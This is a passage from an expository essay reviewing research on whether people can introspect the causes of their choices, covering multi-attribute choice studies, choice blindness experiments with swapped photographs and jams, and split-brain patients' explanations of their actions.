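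MacCoun's experiment combined several of these comparisons. Students rated how much they would like 32 fictitious people, each described by five traits such as intelligence and extraversion. MacCoun asked some students to think aloud, asked others to attend carefully to how they were judging, and gave the rest no special instruction. The students then rated how much each trait had influenced their judgments, some immediately and some a week later. Observers listened to a recording of one student's session and saw the same descriptions and ratings.

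Reports from all 146 participants, including the observers, correlated .35 on average with the actual influences, which was better than chance. MacCoun found no reliable difference between the students and their observers, between immediate and delayed reports, or among the three instructions. But the experiment had only about 16 people for each combination of role and instruction, so it could easily have missed modest differences.

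### What gets into memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought that the argument needed a theory of how people produce reports. Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the small amount of information we are attending to at any moment. We can usually report that information if someone asks immediately. Later we have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which keeps only some of it and needs good cues. We cannot remember what we never attended to, so if someone presses us for it, we have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this is how the inaccurate reports arise.

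Some mental processes put only their result into short-term memory. When we recognise a face, for example, we do not attend to the features we recognise it by. Practice has a similar effect on skills, so a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert no longer notices.

Ericsson and Simon therefore favour asking people to think aloud while they work, without directing them to report particular things. They cite evidence that what people say during a task fits what they do. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But this shows only that people follow the rule they have just stated, and they might still not know why that rule occurred to them.

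Ericsson and Simon found several faults with the questions in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. For example, some experimenters asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average. Nobody could answer that from memory, because people deciding how much shock to take don't compare themselves with participants they have never met. Other questions supplied so much background that people could answer without remembering anything, and experimenters often asked too late. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out an overlooked detail of Maier's two-cord experiment. The people who failed to mention the moving cord were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it.

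The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson had granted that we can report the contents of our minds, and Ericsson and Simon point out that short-term memory holds this kind of information. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, the woman in the first section who took a job could report that she had thought about the training, but not that the sunshine had influenced her. The theory also gives a reason to distrust many everyday explanations, since people usually give them some time after the event.

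People who keep the relevant facts in mind might have better insight into their judgments. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) tested this in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* by partly repeating the job-applicant experiment with 96 management students. They told half to form an overall impression of the applicant and half to memorise as many details as they could. The first group's reports correlated .25 with the actual effects, which was not reliably different from zero, while the second group's correlated .97.

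Yet the two groups gave very similar reports, with a correlation of .85, while their judgments differed. The spilled coffee made the applicant seem nicer to the students who were forming an impression of her, but it had no significant effect on the judgments of those who memorised the details. Beauvois and Cambon conclude that both groups reported the same general beliefs about what influences such judgments, and that the memorisers were accurate because they had also used those beliefs to make their judgments. If so, the memorisers were more accurate without knowing their own minds any better. However, the comparison again uses group averages, so it could have missed knowledge that varied from person to person.

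### A hundred choices between homes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran an observer test that measured each person separately and gave the observers much more information. The five studies included 723 people who made choices and 421 observers. The researchers also surveyed experts. In two studies people chose between imaginary homes to rent, and in another they chose between real films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Each person made 100 choices. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes.

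To work out what had mattered to each person, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, and adds up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each w is a weight and each x is a score. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen has a value of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.64. A smaller home that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen has a value of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.575, so this person should choose the larger one. An observer can infer little about the weights from one choice but can narrow them down considerably from a hundred.

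The models also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide by a single attribute, treat all the attributes she cared about as equally important, or consider only which option was better on each attribute and not by how much. Only 40 per cent of participants seem to have used the standard model without any shortcut. Earlier researchers had assumed everybody did, which could have made some accurate reports look inaccurate.

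After the last choice, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights from the model. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films.

About half of the participants in the home studies, and 15 per cent in the film study, had an easy task because they had decided by a single attribute and only needed to name it. Without them, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People could also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues looked separately at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The averages were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

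People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. In the home studies, 35 and 36 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, and in the film study 47 per cent did. These figures are higher than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, but most people still got at least one shortcut wrong. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process fairly well, if we count caring about size as content and the way of combining size with everything else as process.

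Accuracy also varied greatly between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measures the researchers tried predicted it, including reasoning ability, experience with similar choices and questionnaires about self-insight. People who think they know themselves well may therefore be no better at this task than others.

### The paid observers

Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one person who had made choices in either the first home study or the film study. The observer saw all of that person's choices and then estimated the weights and shortcuts behind them. Only the observers received a bonus for accuracy, so they had more incentive to try hard than the people who had made the choices.

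The observers still did worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlation for weights was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the choosers, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. Observers were also less likely to identify the right combination of shortcuts, though the difference was smaller. A correlation of 0.63 is quite high, which suggests that people could have worked out much of what they reported about the homes by looking back over their choices. But they probably didn't work out all of it this way, because the observers had the same choices in front of them and were less accurate.

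Few experts had expected people to know so much. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and actual weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the shortcuts, however, predicting that 36 per cent of people would report them correctly.

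The people who made the choices had some information that the observers lacked, but it need not have come from introspection. A man who has always hated small flats could report that size mattered to him without remembering anything about the experiment. Morris and colleagues doubt that such prior knowledge of one's own tastes explains the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person choosing. The comparison with similar observers is a weak test, though, since two women of the same age and background may have different ideas about what they want in a home. Morris and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out prior knowledge as the explanation.

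Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check in 1977: ask people how much weight they give each factor before they see the options. If these answers predicted their choices as well as later reports did, the later reports would be no evidence that people had observed themselves choosing, though they might still be evidence that people know what they care about. A person may also remember saying "too much traffic" to herself while choosing, which an observer could not have heard. On Carruthers's view, she would still be interpreting evidence when she concluded that traffic had mattered to her.

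Carlson and colleagues, in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, took a similar approach to motives. Their five experiments, with 2,191 people, compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Again the reports were accurate, and more accurate than observers' inferences. When the experimenters changed people's social preferences, the reports changed accordingly. People relying on a fixed theory of themselves would have kept giving the old answer, though participants could have revised their theories after noticing their new choices. People whose motives differed from their own standards tended to give biased reports of how much they wanted to benefit others.

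### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked about. In the home and film studies, a table named every attribute, and people then answered questions about those attributes. In the stocking study, the influence was something nobody would think to consider. Someone could report exactly how much weight she gave each attribute and still slightly favour whichever home was on the left. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the homes and asked about the attributes, so this tendency would not have counted against her.

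This does not explain the poor results in the job-applicant experiment, where the participants knew all five facts. Perhaps it matters whether people can decide how much weight to give something. A person can decide to choose homes by size and later remember doing so, but she can hardly decide to like someone more for spilling coffee. Similarly, the women in the mood study did not decide how much the weather would affect them. Weiss and Brown analysed each woman's data separately and still found no advantage over outsiders, so group averaging cannot be the whole explanation either.

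Attention and timing may also matter. At the start, Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson had explicitly left open that such an instruction might make people accurate. Because everyone received it, we cannot tell from the results how much it helped, and MacCoun found no reliable benefit from a similar instruction. The questions also came only after the hundredth choice and asked for a general summary, the kind of questioning Ericsson and Simon distrusted. They did allow that people might remember a general procedure if they had used the same one throughout, and many people in the home studies seem to have done so.

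Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that combines a hidden influence with stated attributes. Subtle visual cues can change how people choose between options like these, in ways people would find hard to predict. If people who saw such cues reported the resulting change in their weights, their accuracy would be hard to explain without introspection. If they reported the same weights as people who did not see the cues, they would be wrong about how much size or traffic mattered to them, even though both were listed in the table.

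## What happens when people are handed a choice they did not make?

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of the students who said "Tide" were wrong about why they had said it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify individual errors. They let people choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. If someone praises a feature that only the rejected photograph shows, that person's explanation is false.

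In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called people's failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". Critics now dispute the assumption behind the name, that people who don't mention the swap haven't noticed it.

### The card trick

The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the 15 pairs, each photograph had a card showing the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter slid the hidden card to the participant instead and covered the photograph left behind with a sleeve. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds. The participant then picked up the card and explained the choice while looking at the face they had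 not chosen.

The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. For comparison, the experimenter also asked participants to explain three ordinary choices. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others could take as long as they liked. Johansson and colleagues also varied how alike the faces were. Independent raters gave one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 out of 10 and the other set 3.4.

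Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. Excluding them left 118 participants and 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these swaps at once, or 13 per cent. A swap counted as noticed if the person gave any sign that something had gone wrong, even without saying what it was. People with unlimited time noticed more than the others, but they still caught no more than 27 per cent at once, even with the less similar faces. Overall, similarity made no difference.

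An interview followed, with increasingly pointed questions. The experimenter then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Correct picks counted as detections even if the person had also picked wrong ones. The interview and these picks raised the detection rate to no more than 26 per cent. If the interview had ended after people were asked whether anything had seemed odd, it would have added only one detection. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would notice if someone tried such a swap on them.

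People who catch one swap start watching for the next, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated detection rates without the trials that came after a person's first detection. The rate of immediate detection fell to 8.2 per cent and the overall rate to 20.4 per cent.

The correction removes the effect of suspicion, but it also distorts the detection rate. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 catch all three swaps because they are observant, and the other 80 catch none. The group catches 60 of 300 swaps, or 20 per cent. Discarding the second and third swaps for the 20 observant people leaves 20 detections in 260 swaps, or less than 8 per cent. The rate falls by more than half even though nobody became more suspicious. The true rate at which unsuspecting people notice a swap probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

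### What people said about the wrong face

People explain a choice they never made in much the same way as one they did make. Raters scored both kinds of explanation for certainty, detail and emotion, without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference. The explanations also did not differ in length, laughter, tense or the number of people who could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 per cent of cases.

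The similarity between made-up and ordinary explanations is weak evidence for a radical reading of this result that Johansson and colleagues mention, that people may make up the ordinary ones as well. The explanations averaged only 33 characters after an ordinary choice and 38 after a swap, about the length of "She looks friendly and has nice eyes". Remarks this short leave little room for differences. Sincere people also often sound the same whether they are right or mistaken, because they believe what they are saying either way.

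Some people explained their choice by citing features found only in the photo they were handed. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said she chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as saying that the woman was smiling while they held a picture of a solemn one. Remarks such as "she has a nice face" could apply to either woman. Johansson and colleagues counted an explanation in either of the first two groups only if all the raters agreed.

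The speaker had chosen a blonde, so dark hair cannot have been what attracted her. If she did not notice the swap, she was confabulating, and we can tell this from her answer alone, without comparing group averages. Her error also goes further than that of the shoppers who left out a cause of their choice, the position of the stockings, because she gave a reason that could not have been hers.

Her error, however, begins with a false belief the experimenter gave her about which face she chose. Suppose a cloakroom attendant hands you someone else's coat and you explain that you bought it for the lining. You are wrong about your reason because you are wrong about the coat. Even so, if you had clearly remembered buying yours for its hood, the missing hood would have stopped you. So the woman who talks about dark hair is probably not drawing on a clear memory of why she chose. The person who mentions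 the smile seems to have remembered part of the original reason and reported it without noticing that it no longer fits.

### Jam, moral opinions and money

The result extends beyond one set of photographs. Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2006 with 80 new participants, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, counts at least 60 studies that have reproduced the effect, with materials ranging from voices to monetary gambles.

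Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a supermarket. Their jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so turning a jar upside down replaced one jam with another. The 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then sampled their favourite of each pair again and explained why they preferred it. Each shopper experienced one swap, of either jam or tea.

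Shoppers noticed about 14 per cent of the swaps at once. The total rises to a third if we include shoppers who said later that they had noticed, and those who remarked only that the sample was stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the two products were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or teas smelling of mango and aniseed, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Hall and colleagues had promised half of the shoppers that they could take their chosen product home, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea these shoppers detected fewer swaps than the others did (20 per cent against 46), perhaps because people are less inclined to complain when they are about to receive a gift.

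People sometimes also accept reversals of their moral opinions, which can seem more personal than tastes in jam. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the veil of morality*, used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to moral questions, then asked participants to explain their views. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Because this includes people who accepted only one, the share of reversals accepted could be anywhere between about 35 and 69 per cent. In a similar study of political attitudes before a Swedish election, which the Lund group published in 2013, participants detected only 22 per cent of the altered answers.

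McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked 100 people to choose between investments. The participants detected no more than 37.2 per cent of the swaps. When they missed one, about 20 per cent of their responses implied a real change of preference, but 62 per cent kept to the original preference. So a person can miss a swap without adopting the opposite view, although some other studies report that people's preferences shift afterwards.

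Some people report a swap only when somebody asks. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describe an earlier field study in which pedestrians tried to identify someone they had met and then saw a different face presented as their choice. At first 68.3 per cent said nothing about the change, but in a questionnaire afterwards only 39.8 per cent still appeared unaware of it. Either the questionnaire helped people realise the swap had happened, or many had noticed and kept quiet.

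### Noticing without saying so

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a team at the University of Tübingen tested whether people notice a swap without mentioning it. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and in another, 23 people chose between black-and-white pictures of women's faces. Everyone saw 30 pairs, and the researchers swapped the pictures after eight of the choices. People looked at the swapped picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

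| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps people picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Swaps people neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |
| Unswapped pairs people wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them said afterwards that they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had nevertheless given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If those eight remembered correctly, they were not confabulating, because they knew they were explaining a choice they had not made. Many of the people who reported only some of the swaps had at first blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key.

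Picking out a swap later does not prove that someone noticed it at the time. A man who looks at the sheet, much prefers the picture on the left, and remembers explaining the one on the right can infer that the researchers swapped them. The Tübingen team accept that such inferences may have affected their results. But before the researchers revealed anything, 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special. That is harder to explain as an inference made later. In the 2005 experiment, similar questions had produced one additional detection.

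The two experiments differed in several ways that could account for this. The Tübingen participants experienced eight swaps instead of three, and they had five seconds to take in each one before they had to speak. People can also blame a wrong picture on a computer error, whereas someone who has pointed at one card and received another must doubt either her memory or the experimenter. The people in the photograph experiment were guessing which picture had scored higher in a photography competition rather than choosing their own favourites, so they may have had little personal stake in the answer.

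The experiment with faces is closer to the original, and its results give less support to the idea that people notice swaps without saying so. People later picked out only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, but they wrongly picked just 9 per cent of the unswapped pairs, so some of those who seemed blind to a swap had probably noticed it. For the rest, we cannot tell whether they had missed the swap or had forgotten which of many unfamiliar faces was involved.

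The Tübingen team also measured people's pupils, which tend to widen when people see something surprising. Pupils widened during swaps whether or not people reported the swap. With faces, they widened even for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. The researchers take the widening to mean that people noticed, but the brain might register a mismatch that never reaches awareness. Vogel cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which people's pupils differed very little between unnoticed swaps and ordinary trials. The Tübingen team cite the same study as evidence that pupils did widen when people reported nothing. Both descriptions could be accurate if the effect was small but consistent.

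### Expecting the right card

If people stay silent mainly out of politeness or because they think the swaps are part of the procedure, they should report the swaps when asked to look out for them. Vogel tested this online with 200 people who chose between faces. After each choice, they saw what was supposedly the chosen face and could press a button to say that they preferred the other one. Vogel told half of them that some pictures would be wrong and asked them to catch these. The warned group missed 24 per cent of the swaps, compared with 58 per cent in the other group.

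People told to catch swaps had no reason to keep quiet about one, so the 24 per cent suggests that some failures to notice are genuine, though a few people may have been careless or changed their minds. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret, because the warning made it acceptable to object but also told people what to look for. Warnings do not always help this much. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) found that warned participants noticed swaps sooner but not more often.

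Vogel proposes that two processes decide whether someone accepts a swapped picture. One compares what the person sees with what she intended and produces an error signal if they differ. The other weighs this signal against her other beliefs, including how likely it is that anyone would hand her the wrong picture. People who reach for a bottle of beer do not normally end up holding a glass of milk, so a faint sense that something is off may not make them suspect a swap. If Vogel is right, people should become more trusting as they receive more correct pictures. In her online study, the later the first swap came, the less likely unwarned participants were to notice it.

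In another of Vogel's experiments, which reversed the usual situation, eighty people moved a cursor to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the computer pushed the cursor to the other face but still presented the one they had wanted. People rejected it in 59 per cent of these trials, with high confidence. They seem to have reasoned that if the cursor went to the wrong face, the result must be wrong too. If so, people sometimes work out what they chose from what they appear to have done, even a moment after choosing.

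Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people while they silently explained their choices. Regions that people use to think about other minds were more active after an undetected swap than after an ordinary choice. Vogel takes this as evidence that we explain ourselves the same way we explain others. But if so, these regions should be active in both cases, so Vogel adds that a swap takes extra effort because a remaining memory of the real choice conflicts with the false belief about it. The extra activity could also come from people who silently noticed the swap and wondered what the experimenter was up to, since that too involves thinking about another mind.

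### Weak preferences and poor memories

People may also let a swap pass because they hardly cared which option they got. They notice more swaps when they are confident in a choice or have a strong preference. In one study cited by the Tübingen team, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. Some of the team's own participants said that the choice had been a toss-up. Some talked themselves into liking the picture on the screen, and they may sincerely have come to prefer it, even if they were wrong about what they had preferred before.

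Indifference does not explain everything, however. Vogel cites several studies in which people chose consistently when they saw the same pairs again without a swap, so they were not choosing at random. Even an indifferent person could see that a dark-haired woman had replaced a blonde one. People also missed swaps when they had looked at the faces. In a version of the task that Johansson and colleagues ran before the 2005 experiment, an eye tracker confirmed that participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they caught only 37 per cent of the swaps.

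Even people who looked may have forgotten what they chose. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, which may be why the Tübingen participants were so much worse at spotting swapped faces than swapped photographs. In the pedestrian study, people who had correctly identified the person they met were more likely to realise later that they had seen the wrong face. But Vogel points to a study in which people recognised faces with 84 per cent accuracy after a choice blindness task, and to another in which they remembered the options from swapped and ordinary trials equally well. Many people therefore seem to remember enough to catch a swap, but they may not consult their memory when someone hands them a picture and asks them to explain their choice.

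### Asking how instead of why

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could recover such memories with help. They repeated the card experiment with 30 French students, using the photographs from the Lund group's 2006 study. The plan was to swap the chosen card three times for each student. In two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the wrong face as usual and asked the student to look at it carefully and explain the choice. In the other, the card stayed face down while the experimenter interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

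The interviewer asked the student to think back to the moment when the two pictures appeared, to hear the question and see the faces again in her mind, and then to describe what happened next. If she said she first looked at the face on the right, the interviewer asked what she looked at first in that face. Whenever she drifted into general remarks about her tastes, the interviewer brought her back to that one choice. The interviewer directed her attention but never suggested any features of the faces or asked why she had made her choice.

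Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps that came with an interview (20 of 25) and 33 per cent of the others (16 of 48). The original face had been out of sight for far longer in the interview condition, so forgetting should have produced the opposite result. The students had looked at the pairs for about the same time in both conditions before choosing, and could not know in advance which choices would lead to an interview. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people usually still have the memory of the original face, but a question beginning with "why" prompts them to justify the picture in front of them instead of remembering.

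The figure of 80 per cent needs qualification because students noticed only eight of the 25 swaps when they turned the card over, compared with five of 48 without an interview. The other 12 detections came only when the experimenter questioned them at the end or revealed the trick. By then, the long interview had made one picture stand out, so a student trying to think of a suspicious one could easily name it. Some students did identify the picture as the one they had answered so many questions about.

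The interviewer also knew about the swap, having carried it out. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces and argue that using a different interviewer would have changed the original procedure. But a transcript does not record tone of voice or an expectant look. Half an hour of questions about one card might also make anyone suspicious of it. Guessing afterwards is less of a concern for the difference in immediate detection, 32 per cent against 10, but that difference rests on only 13 detections.

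If the effect is real, it supports Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask people to describe what they did and to avoid questions that invite them to infer an answer. It also limits what we can learn about memory from choice blindness, because a person who defends the wrong face may still be able to remember the right one, and perhaps some of what attracted her to it.

The interviews produced much richer accounts than the ordinary question, averaging 2,900 words against 208. Some students described comparing the faces feature by feature. Others mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper, or imagined saying hello to each woman and seeing how she would react. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that these descriptions must be reliable because the same acts of recall enabled students to catch the swaps.

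That does not follow, because a student can remember correctly that she chose the blonde woman and still be wrong that she chose her for her smile. The swap tests only whether the student remembers the face. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest testing some of what people say about how they chose by recording their eye movements as they choose. If a student says she looked at the face on the left first, the recording would show whether she did.

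## What do split-brain patients' explanations show?

Split-brain patients, unlike people handed the wrong photograph, sometimes have to explain an action when the part of the brain that produces speech never received the information that prompted it. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, so an experimenter can show something to only one half. If a patient acts on something shown only to the half that doesn't produce speech, the experimenter knows why, but the half that produces speech has no direct access to the reason.

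### Half a view each

Split-brain surgery is a last resort for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, to help keep seizures from spreading. The two halves of the brain, or hemispheres, communicate mainly through these fibres. Patients recover well. In *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) describe people who hold normal conversations, move in a coordinated way and in many cases have jobs. Michael Gazzaniga began testing such patients as a graduate student in 1961. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga*, he recalls that researchers had reported since the 1940s that splitting the human brain had no detectable effect.

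The difference appears only when information reaches one hemisphere alone. This is possible with vision because each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point you are looking at. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, seated their patient about a metre from a screen, asked him to look at a dot in the middle, and flashed words to one side of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for his eyes to move towards them. In most people, the corpus callosum would then have passed the information to the other hemisphere, but in this patient it stayed in the hemisphere that received it.

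Control of the hands crosses over too, so the right hemisphere guides the left hand. Speech usually comes from the left hemisphere only. Gazzaniga explains in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that when he flashed a picture to the right of centre, his patients could describe it. When he flashed it to the left, they said they had seen nothing, but they could still point to a similar object.

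Marinsek and Gazzaniga write as if a split-brain patient were two people, only one of whom can speak, but they warn that they do this for convenience. They use "the left hemisphere" as shorthand for the whole patient minus the disconnected right hemisphere.

### The chicken and the shovel

Researchers had studied split-brain patients for about fifteen years (twenty-five, as Gazzaniga remembers it) before they began asking them to explain what they did. Gazzaniga writes in History News Network's *The brain privileges storytelling* that in 1976 he and his student Joseph LeDoux were cataloguing what each hemisphere could do in a teenage boy known as P.S. The boy had severe convulsions at about age two and intractable seizures from age ten, and surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976.

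In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. He then had to point to the pictures in front of him that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, which goes with snow, so both hemispheres had chosen correctly.

Gazzaniga then asked P.S., "sort of confrontationally", why he had pointed to the chicken and the shovel. According to Gazzaniga's account in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness*, P.S. answered that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

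The first half of this answer is right and the second is wrong, though P.S. gave them together. His speaking hemisphere had seen the claw but not the snow. But P.S. could see the shovel under his left hand, and shovels can be used to clean chicken sheds. A stranger who had seen the claw and watched both hands, but knew nothing about the snow, could have given the same explanation.

Commands can have similar results. Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient whose right hemisphere received the command to stand up. The patient stood and, when asked why, claimed to be thirsty and want a drink. This goes further than linking a shovel to a chicken, because the patient gave a desire as the reason for standing. The patient may have been thirsty, but the command prompted the action.

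In another test, an experimenter flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left. The patient drew a smiling face. Asked why, the patient replied, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?"

### Two claims about the interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux proposed that a process in the left hemisphere, which they called the interpreter, looks for explanations of whatever the person does, including actions that began elsewhere in the brain. Gazzaniga claims that the interpreter invents explanations in split-brain patients when the right hemisphere has produced an action, and that it works the same way in everyone. "We do that all day long," he told the MPR News interviewer after describing the shovel.

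If the second claim is true, the surgery only exposes something that normal communication between the hemispheres hides. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) restates this idea without new evidence from patients. Marinsek and Gazzaniga are more cautious, writing only that the interpreter "likely" contributes to healthy people's sense of being unified and in control of what they do.

### A few good stories

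One clear case is enough to show that a split-brain patient can give a fluent explanation without access to the real one, but it cannot show how often this happens. LeDoux and colleagues' 1977 report on P.S. describes the equipment and his answers in some detail, but it does not include the chicken test or any question about why he did something. Writers usually cite the test from Gazzaniga and LeDoux's 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*, and Gazzaniga has retold it many times. His 1998 article and his 2016 paper with Marinsek recount individual episodes without reporting how many times experimenters asked "why?" or what share of the replies were confabulations.

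Details also change in the retelling. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a patient who said they got up because they wanted a drink, but in this version the command is "walk". This could be a separate occasion or the same one misremembered. In 1977, LeDoux and colleagues reported that P.S.'s left hemisphere had spelled out "silly" to describe his mood, while Marinsek and Gazzaniga attribute the word to his right hemisphere. Neither discrepancy matters much in itself, but researchers in this field rely on a few memorable replies, so they need an exact record of them.

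Single episodes can also mislead the people who witness them. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone once flashed "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. The researchers first thought the hemispheres had combined the words. Then they tried "sky" and "scraper", and the patient drew a sky above a scraper instead of a tall building. Only after this second test did they realize that each hemisphere had drawn its own word on the same sheet of paper.

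Some patients do not make anything up. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, describe film of a patient called Joe, whose right hemisphere received a picture of a saw and whose left received a picture of a hammer. Joe drew a saw with his left hand but told Gazzaniga he had seen a hammer. When Gazzaniga asked why he had drawn a saw, Joe said he didn't know. He could easily have given a plausible answer, such as that saws and hammers belong in the same toolbox, but he did not. On another occasion his left hand drew a cowboy hat in response to the word "Texas". According to *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, his comments showed no insight into why.

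Marinsek and Gazzaniga quote an earlier paper in which Gazzaniga wrote that the interpreter is "driven to generate explanations and hypotheses regardless of circumstances". Neither Joe's reply nor the complaint of a patient from 1940 fits this description. The patient found herself opening a door with her right hand while her left tried to push it shut. She said that the muscles on her left side did not coordinate well with the rest of her body. She was also mistaken, but she disowned the action rather than inventing a reason for wanting the door closed.

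The patients' tone is also hard to judge. "Who wants a sad face around?" could be a joke. Another patient, L.B., gave three pictures in a row a thumbs-down and, when the experimenter queried the third, said "Guess I'm antisocial", which could also be a joke. When Gazzaniga pressed him for a connection between two pictures, P.S. may have offered the chicken shed as a sensible guess. In that case, he was confabulating only if he believed it was his actual reason for pointing.

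Fiala and Nichols, who argue that people usually confabulate with little confidence, call for controlled studies. In such a study, researchers could give a patient many commands, mixed with tasks whose reasons the left hemisphere does know, and record every reply, including "I don't know", and how sure the patient was. Fewer people need the operation now, but researchers still recruit new groups of patients.

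### What the silent hemisphere reported

P.S. was unusual because he could read with his right hemisphere and answer by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. LeDoux and colleagues asked him questions aloud but left out the key words, which they flashed to his right hemisphere. He spelled "Paul" when asked "Who are you?" He named his girlfriend, Liz, as his favourite girl and described his mood as "good". He spelled "automobile race" as the job he would choose, although he often said aloud that he was going to be a draftsman. He could not name any of the flashed words aloud, which confirms that his left hemisphere had not received them.

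He also rated words, with each hemisphere answering separately. In the first session, the hemispheres' ratings differed by at least four points on a seven-point scale for six of the words. The right hemisphere's ratings were usually more negative, even for P.S.'s own name. About a month later, on a different scale, the hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of 16 words. In another laboratory, the ratings from L.B.'s two hemispheres also agreed. His right hemisphere gave a thumbs-down to Hitler and a thumbs-up to Churchill, which matched what he said aloud.

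Marinsek and Gazzaniga conclude that both hemispheres can introspect. They consider whether L.B. had merely learned to associate Hitler with bad things, but they think P.S.'s spelled answers go beyond simple associations because he could have spelled anything. "Liz" is weaker evidence than "automobile race", because any friend of his could have supplied it, while "automobile race" differs from what he told people. But they use "introspection" to mean access to one's own moods, desires and opinions. Their evidence does not rule out that the right hemisphere worked some of these out from memories and feelings, as Katherine did when she concluded that she wanted another child.

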